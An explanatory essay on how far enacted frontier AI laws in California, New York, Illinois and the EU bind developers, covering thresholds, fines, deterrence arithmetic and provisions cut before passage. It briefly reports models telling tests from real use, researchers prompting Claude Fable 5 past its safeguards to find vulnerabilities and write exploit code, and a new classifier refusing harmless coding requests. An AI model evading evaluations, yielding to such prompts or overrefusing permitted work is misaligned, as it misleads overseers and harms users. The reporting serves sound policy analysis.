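# How far enacted AI laws constrain frontier AI developers

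## The developers, the laws and the argument

Frontier AI laws are statutes aimed at the few companies that build the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union regulates the same companies through a chapter of its AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent. In one form or another, all four laws require developers to set out how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. People disagree about whether these requirements change what the companies would have done anyway. The answer affects how much to expect from AI governance work in general.

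### Who the developers are

The laws concern foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data and can then write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. The EU calls them general-purpose AI models. The most capable are frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from March 2025 by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

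"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so the American ones define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the initial training. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer.

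The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the demanding duties fall on large developers. A new lab with a very large model but little revenue therefore has light duties, unless a bigger company controls it, since the parent's revenue then counts too. A company whose models all stay under the computing threshold has no duties, however high its revenue.

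It is hard to say how many companies this covers, because developers mostly don't disclose how much computation they use to train their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On that count the state laws would reach two companies, but these are outside estimates and the true number may well be higher. The EU sets its threshold for the heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also designate a model below that threshold.

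### Severe risks and safety frameworks

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines by two requirements that must both be met. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal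 government.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. It also warns that such tests are becoming less reliable, as models more often distinguish a test from real use.

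The EU covers a wider range of risks, which it calls systemic risks. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The main instrument against these risks is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits them. Typically, the developer names capabilities that would concern it, such as real competence at helping someone build a weapon, sets thresholds for them, and tests its models against those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer applies the safeguards specified for that level and reviews whether they are sufficient before release. SB 53's term for this document is "frontier AI framework".

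Companies were writing these frameworks before any legislature required them to. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated a framework in 2025. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Critics of the law emphasize that the practice already existed, while its defenders point to the gaps in reporting.

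### The four laws

California came first, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the statute defines narrowly, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

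New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

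In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same two thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect in January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins in 2028, along with a yearly outside audit that neither of the other states requires.

The EU AI Act is a much larger law, and most of it concerns uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Its chapter on general-purpose models has bound their providers since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a code of practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code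 as a voluntary tool that providers can use to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign.

| Law | Enacted | Start | Heaviest duties fall on | Highest fine |
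|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
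| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025; Commission enforcement August 2026 | Providers of models above 10^25 operations or designated by the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

### The argument against expecting much

The sceptical case runs as follows.

1. Lawmakers removed the provisions that would have limited development.
2. What remains is disclosure against standards that the developers choose, voluntary codes, and duties that start later.
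3. Enforcement is thin.
4. Rules of this kind change little of what developers do.
5. Future laws will resemble these.

Governance work (writing, passing and applying rules for AI developers) is therefore less promising than the series of new statutes makes it look.

Commentators largely agree that the strongest provisions did not become law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" were enacted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the Californian statute as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. New York's final law also requires less of developers than the version the legislature first passed, and Andrews,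 in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the change to pressure from the technology industry.

The governors who signed these laws defend the result. Hochul had objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she presented the version she signed as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Newsom offered SB 53 to other states as a blueprint. His complaint about SB 1047 had been that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. (SB 53 has a computing threshold too.)

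Yoshua Bengio partly agrees with the sceptics about self-chosen standards. He chaired the group that drafted the EU code's measures on technical risk mitigation, and during the dispute over outside evaluations he insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". He still considered rule-making worthwhile, as his work on the code shows. Newsom's veto led to the work of Bommasani and colleagues, who go further in defending disclosure. They took no position on any bill, but they found the industry opaque in key areas. They argued that published information, backed by whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, can advance accountability and competition and give later policymakers the evidence they lack. They call this "trust but verify". They consider a transparency duty, which requires developers to publish or report information but not to reach a given level of safety,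 a sensible place to begin.

The argument that enforcement is weak starts with the fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. New York's amendment cut its maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Europe's fines are larger, but the Commission has shown no hurry to impose them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which the European Commission published ahead of the August 2026 start, calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice" and states that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

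Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* takes quite a different view of the European position. It ranks the AI Office's powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, because the office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The Commission adds that it can require a provider to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model from the market. New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Much of this disagreement arises because some people look at what powers officials have, while others look at how often officials use them.

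The argument depends mostly on the claim that such rules change little. If companies published frameworks before the law required it, a law requiring frameworks may not change what they do. CSIS welcomes the convergence on frameworks but describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Lawmakers answer that voluntary practice is uneven and that a company can abandon it. The California Legislature wrote that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary for that reason. Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker, at the signing in Illinois, described the alternative to guardrails as letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability while ordinary people suffer the consequences.

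The pending bills give the sceptics some support. Massachusetts and Michigan have bills built around the same published frameworks, and members of Congress are drawing on the same core elements for a possible federal law. CSIS welcomes this, regarding the states as test beds whose experience can and should inform a national statute. The California Legislature also wrote in its findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day call for further legislation. A sceptic would expect any such law to take the same approach, while an optimist would cite Illinois, which copied most of California's law and then added the audits.

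The conclusion would give someone deciding where to put money or a career a reason to favour technical safety research, which tries to make models behave as intended and tests whether they do. But favouring it means comparing two kinds of work, which also requires some estimate of what technical research can achieve if the law does little to make companies use it.

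## What makes a law binding on a developer

A rule is legally binding if someone has a duty to obey it and an authority can act against them when they don't. It is binding in effect if it changes what they do. SB 53 is legally binding, and few sceptics would deny that, but they complain that developers behave much as they would have without it. A voluntary code or an official's informal request can be binding in effect without being legally binding, if a company follows it because refusing would be too expensive.

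The sceptical argument is about conduct. For that purpose, a binding constraint is a legal rule that makes a developer act differently from how it would have acted without the rule. Nobody can observe what a company would have done in a world without the law, so the definition needs tests that people can apply to a real statute and a real company. A rule is likely to bind if:

1. someone other than the developer sets the standard;
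2. the standard demands more than the developer would do anyway;
3. the rule is in force now;
4. the authorities can detect a breach;
5. the expected cost of a breach exceeds the gain from it.

A rule that fails one of these tests can still have some influence, but each failure gives the developer a way to carry on as before.

### Applying the tests

It matters who sets the standard a developer must meet. California's SB 53, for example, lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models. The developer decides what the framework says about each topic, and the law does not set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model.

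Whether a rule demands more than a developer would do anyway depends on the developer and the date. A duty that matches the leading companies' current practice can still bind a developer whose safety practice falls well below theirs. It can also bind a leading company later, if competition would otherwise have led it to drop the practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

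A rule can also be in force before anyone can enforce it. The EU's duties on new general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could investigate or fine anyone, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Companies sometimes prepare early for a law, which a test based only on the present will miss, but until enforcement starts they can abandon those preparations without legal penalty.

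Breaches of some duties are easier to detect than others. Anyone can check a developer's website to see whether it has published a framework, but it is much harder to establish that the developer has broken one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Under a framework that says the company "may consider" a pause, a company that considers one and then continues development has not committed a breach.

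### Disclosure and conduct

Most of SB 53 consists of transparency duties, which O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) lists. Large developers must review their published frameworks every year, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments in that report and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The statute requires smaller frontier developers to report only the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the company.

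A substantive duty requires or forbids something in how a developer builds or releases a model, by a standard the developer did not choose. An example would be a ban on releasing any model that fails a government test. A developer could meet all of its publication duties under SB 53 and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous, as long as its framework allowed the release and it described the results honestly.

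A developer's duty to follow its own framework is harder to classify. The duty governs conduct as well as disclosure, but the developer chose the standard and can revise it. After a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on severe risks and report a danger. The legislature set that standard, but it applies to how a company treats its staff and not to how it builds a model.

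Transparency duties can still be binding. A law that makes a company publish risk assessments it would have kept private changes what the company does. Whether publication then changes anything about the models depends on what customers, investors, employees and officials do with the information.

### When a penalty deters

Economists describe compliance as a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that an authority detects a breach and penalises it, *F* the penalty, *C* the other costs the developer can expect from the breach, and *G* what it gains by breaking the rule. The rule deters if

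*p* × *F* + *C* > *G*

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar condition for data protection, with figures in crore (ten million) Indian rupees. Complying costs a company 10 crore a year. If it doesn't comply, it has a 15% chance of incurring both a 250 crore fine and a 100 crore reputational loss. The expected cost of not complying is therefore 0.15 × 350, or 52.5 crore, so the company complies, as it would at any probability above roughly 3%. When fines are this large relative to the cost of complying, compliance depends on whether the regulator has the means to detect breaches.

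The maximum penalties in the American frontier laws are much lower, at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Under California's SB 53, the amount depends on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows that the attorney general also brings cases under New York's RAISE Act, which gives private citizens no right to sue.

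The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine providers for breaching the main duties, and also for withholding documents, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

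Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, and obeying a rule would delay a release and cost it 5% of one month's revenue. A month's revenue is about $4.17 billion, so the developer gains about $208 million by breaking the rule. Leaving other costs aside for now, the three laws compare as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Time taken to earn it | What would outweigh a $208 million gain |
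|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About ten and a half minutes | Some 208 maximum penalties, imposed with certainty |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Ten and a half minutes, then about half an hour | About 70 maximum penalties, imposed with certainty |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | About eleven days | One maximum fine at a probability near 14% |

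These figures are illustrative, and several of the assumptions behind them could be wrong. EU fines are based on the previous year's turnover, so the maximum fine for a fast-growing company lags behind its current turnover. If this developer took in only $20 billion the year before, the maximum would be $600 million, and the Commission would need a 35% chance of imposing it to deter the developer. The calculation also assumes a fine of the full 3%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments a provider has made under the code of practice, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine. A fine of $150 million, a tenth of the original $1.5 billion maximum, would not deter this developer even if it were certain.

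In California, the size of a developer's penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The statute does not specify how to count violations, and Stelling and colleagues describe what violates a framework as legally unclear. If a court counted each day of non-compliance separately, a developer in breach for seven months could face more than $208 million in penalties. If it counted each release once, the maximum penalty for one release would be $1 million.

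A low cap on fines matters less when a duty costs little to meet. A developer that already has a safety framework spends very little to publish it online, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine outweighs the expense. The same fine is far too small to make a developer accept a delay that would cost $208 million. California's penalties are therefore reasonably well suited to enforcing SB 53's publication duties, but poorly suited to enforcing the duty to follow a framework when doing so becomes expensive.

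*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) makes a similar point about European privacy law. A €1 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of €10,000, and even the full million would not dissuade a company with billions in profit. It quotes the legal scholar Black: "when compliance becomes a matter of risk management, non-compliance becomes an option." It also cites Faure's worry, from environmental law, that a polluter who pays a very low fine learns the wrong lesson. But it acknowledges that companies may obey for reasons other than fines, and that some break rules only because they don't know them. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that has more than $500 million in revenue and can afford lawyers, but the other reasons for obeying could matter a good deal.

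### Costs other than fines

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Unlike with a fine, a company cannot pay and carry on, because further disobedience is contempt of court. SB 53's penalty section sets monetary penalties and does not mention injunctions. The act makes injunctions available to employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, and it preserves remedies under other laws. An attorney general who wanted to stop a release would probably have to rely on those other laws.

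The financial loss from a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their standing affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. If the developer in the example lost 0.5% of a year's revenue because customers left, that would cost it $250 million, more than it gained from the breach. A small loss of trust could therefore make the breach unprofitable, which California's fine cannot do. But this would happen only if customers or staff found out about the breach and cared about it, and a breach of a vaguely worded framework may never attract public attention.

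The most severe consequence is losing the product. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the EU can request that a provider withdraw a model, but a provider that refuses faces the same fines as for other breaches. If a provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The developer in the example earns about $137 million a day. If one model brought in a third of that, withdrawing it worldwide would cost up to $46 million a day, and the total would pass $208 million within five days. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's other models, and an EU withdrawal would affect only European sales. Even so, a credible threat of withdrawal could deter a company that treats fines as a business expense.

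### The export-control order of June 2026

Such an order can bind strongly, as a US case from June 2026 shows. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government directed the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer.

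The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The same account says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

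This order easily passes all five tests. The Commerce Department set the terms. Anthropic had just launched the models and publicly disagreed with the order, so it would almost certainly have kept selling them otherwise. The order took effect at once, and any customer could see whether the models were available. Wilful violations of US export controls are crimes, so defying the order would have risked criminal penalties as well as revenue.

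None of this relied on an AI statute. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The department used a procedure that lets it tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export a given item. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none.

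The order's legal basis was weak enough that a court might have rejected it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "novel and uncertain". Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and get answers without ever receiving its source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had earlier classified comparable cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Anthropic obeyed the order anyway, so it was binding in effect while its validity was still in dispute.

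Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. It is less clear that the public became safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reported that government testers rated both its old and its new safeguards as extremely strong. A rule can be strictly binding and still target the wrong problem, which is one reason Anthropic argued that a power to block unsafe releases should rest on a transparent statutory process.

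The administration has since moved towards a standing arrangement. In early August it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models, but it has not made the text public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also describes it as licensing in practice, and notes that outsiders still do not know which models it covers or who has been allowed to read it. After June, a developer has good reason to cooperate whatever the framework's legal status. But as long as the text stays secret, outsiders cannot check what it requires or whether a developer has complied.

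## Provisions removed before the laws passed

The Commerce Department used export law to take Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. State officials in California and New York have no comparable power under their AI laws, but both legislatures once passed bills that would have given them something close to it. The bills would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and New York's governor signed the second only after legislators agreed to replace its text. Lawmakers in California and officials in Brussels also dropped other provisions, including outside audits and rules making it easier to sue over harm from AI.

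### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model.

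SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest models the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a training run that cost $1 billion.

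Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a policy counsel at a group that backed the bill, lists the changes. The most important one limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so a developer that simply failed to write a safety protocol was no longer likely to be fined. Developers also had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", which brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law. The amendments dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury for false compliance statements, and the explicit mention of shutdown or deletion as something a court could order.

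Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. They would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and subjected auditors to binding rules and fines for misrepresentation. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits Anthropic with the August changes.

San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters, and that opponents argued the cost of testing and other safety requirements could cripple startups. The startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety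 bill* answers that perjury requires wilfully stating something the speaker knows to be false, and the August amendments removed the perjury clause anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce remained opposed after the amendments. When Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, CalChamber (2024) thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects to the bill's thresholds based on size and cost. It also objects that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for consequences that were "clear and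 enforceable".

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, addresses few of these objections. It keeps the computing threshold, adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from most duties, and applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. The expert report he commissioned after the veto supplied some of the evidence he had asked for, but it also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size and favoured third-party evaluation, which SB 53 does not require. The most obvious difference from the bill he vetoed is that SB 53 lacks the release ban, the shutdown duty and the audits. His stated reasons explain his change of mind rather poorly, though this doesn't prove that those provisions were his real objection.

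### SB 53 from July to September 2025

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added duties for frontier developers that summer, and the Assembly's privacy committee then made them stricter. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

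The auditors would have reported whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. Reporting unclear provisions would have addressed the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks. The audit requirement was in the bill for about seven weeks and had been removed by 5 September.

The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill and attributes them to "opposition concerns". These included raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removing the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models themselves. The attorney general also lost the power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes and the legislature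 will have to pass them. However, the final law does cover companies below the revenue threshold, which the July text had exempted altogether. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about new models.

Other changes reduced what outsiders can find out. The July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The final law requires them only to send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. The July text would also have protected all employees who reported dangers, as well as contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. The final text protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee pointed out that this excludes outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition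 of a reportable incident and added an exception for false statements made in good faith.

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which critics often cite, applies to only one kind of breach. The July text set different maximums depending on whether the developer acted knowingly and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

| Breach by a large developer | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the final law |
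|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no such risk | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first breach | $1 million |
| Knowing without such risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

A company that knowingly refused to publish a framework, without endangering anyone, would have risked a $100,000 fine under the July text and now risks $1 million. The amount depends on severity, so a report filed a week late is unlikely to draw a fine near the maximum. The change benefits developers that repeatedly and knowingly endanger people, which is the case where a high ceiling matters most. San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for an event with 50 casualties comes to $20,000 a person. But the fine is a punishment for breaching the act, and victims could still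 seek compensation under other law.

One late change strengthened the bill. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol. The September text added "comply with" and made a developer's failure to follow its own framework punishable by a fine. Without this change, a company could have argued more easily that its framework only described its plans.

It is hard to establish who asked for which edit. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they couldn't explain individual changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety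 law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that when the newspaper later requested records, the committee disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes one cut in the detail of disclosures partly to industry requests.

In letters from lobbyists, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for SB 53 to target risky models regardless of the developer's size. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and no duty to justify redactions. Lawmakers granted none of these requests in full, although they did shrink the whistleblower section. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. SB 53 allows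 something similar only for incident reports, and only where the state has approved an equivalent federal standard. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents' objections had shifted from liability to paperwork, trade secrets and the difficulty of complying with different state laws. They raised these objections mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. The release ban was gone, so they had less to campaign against.

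### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also included a release ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

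The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. State officials could have read its safety protocol with almost nothing blacked out. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

That autumn, San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's. In December, Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it. New York also faced pressure from Washington, as President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week earlier, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reported that Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original act, introduced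 the amending bill in January and that the state Senate passed it 58 to 1.

The amending bill repealed the original text and replaced it in full. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as replaced, has no release ban and no general duty to put safeguards in place. Officials no longer have a right to see unredacted protocols on request, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions. The fines are 90% lower. The Act requires large developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and to follow what they have described.

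The version of the RAISE Act that legislators introduced in March 2025 included audits and whistleblower protection, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, but the bill that passed that June did not. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly lists both among the provisions that the later amendments removed. Hochul was therefore responsible for the loss of the release ban but not the audits.

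The rewrite also required developers to publish a report with each new model and lowered the threshold for catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50. Before a large developer can build, release or run a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Any company can meet this condition by filing and paying, however dangerous its model. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules, a power that California did not give its own agency, according to Cooley.

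The injunction was probably a greater loss than the higher fines. The developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would gain $208 million by avoiding a delay. Under the original ceilings, eight maximum penalties would have outweighed that gain, compared with about 70 now, but eight is still a lot for one release. A court order would have stopped the release no matter how much the company could afford to pay.

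### Cuts in Europe

The EU's code of practice went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 before the final version appeared in July. The early drafts would have required providers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. The final code requires all these providers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they identify other risks, but they have more room to decide that a given threat isn't serious enough to pursue.

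The code could not repeal anything in the AI Act, so a provider's legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks stayed the same while the drafters argued over how to demonstrate compliance. In California and New York, by contrast, once a clause was deleted, no wider duty in the statute covered the same ground.

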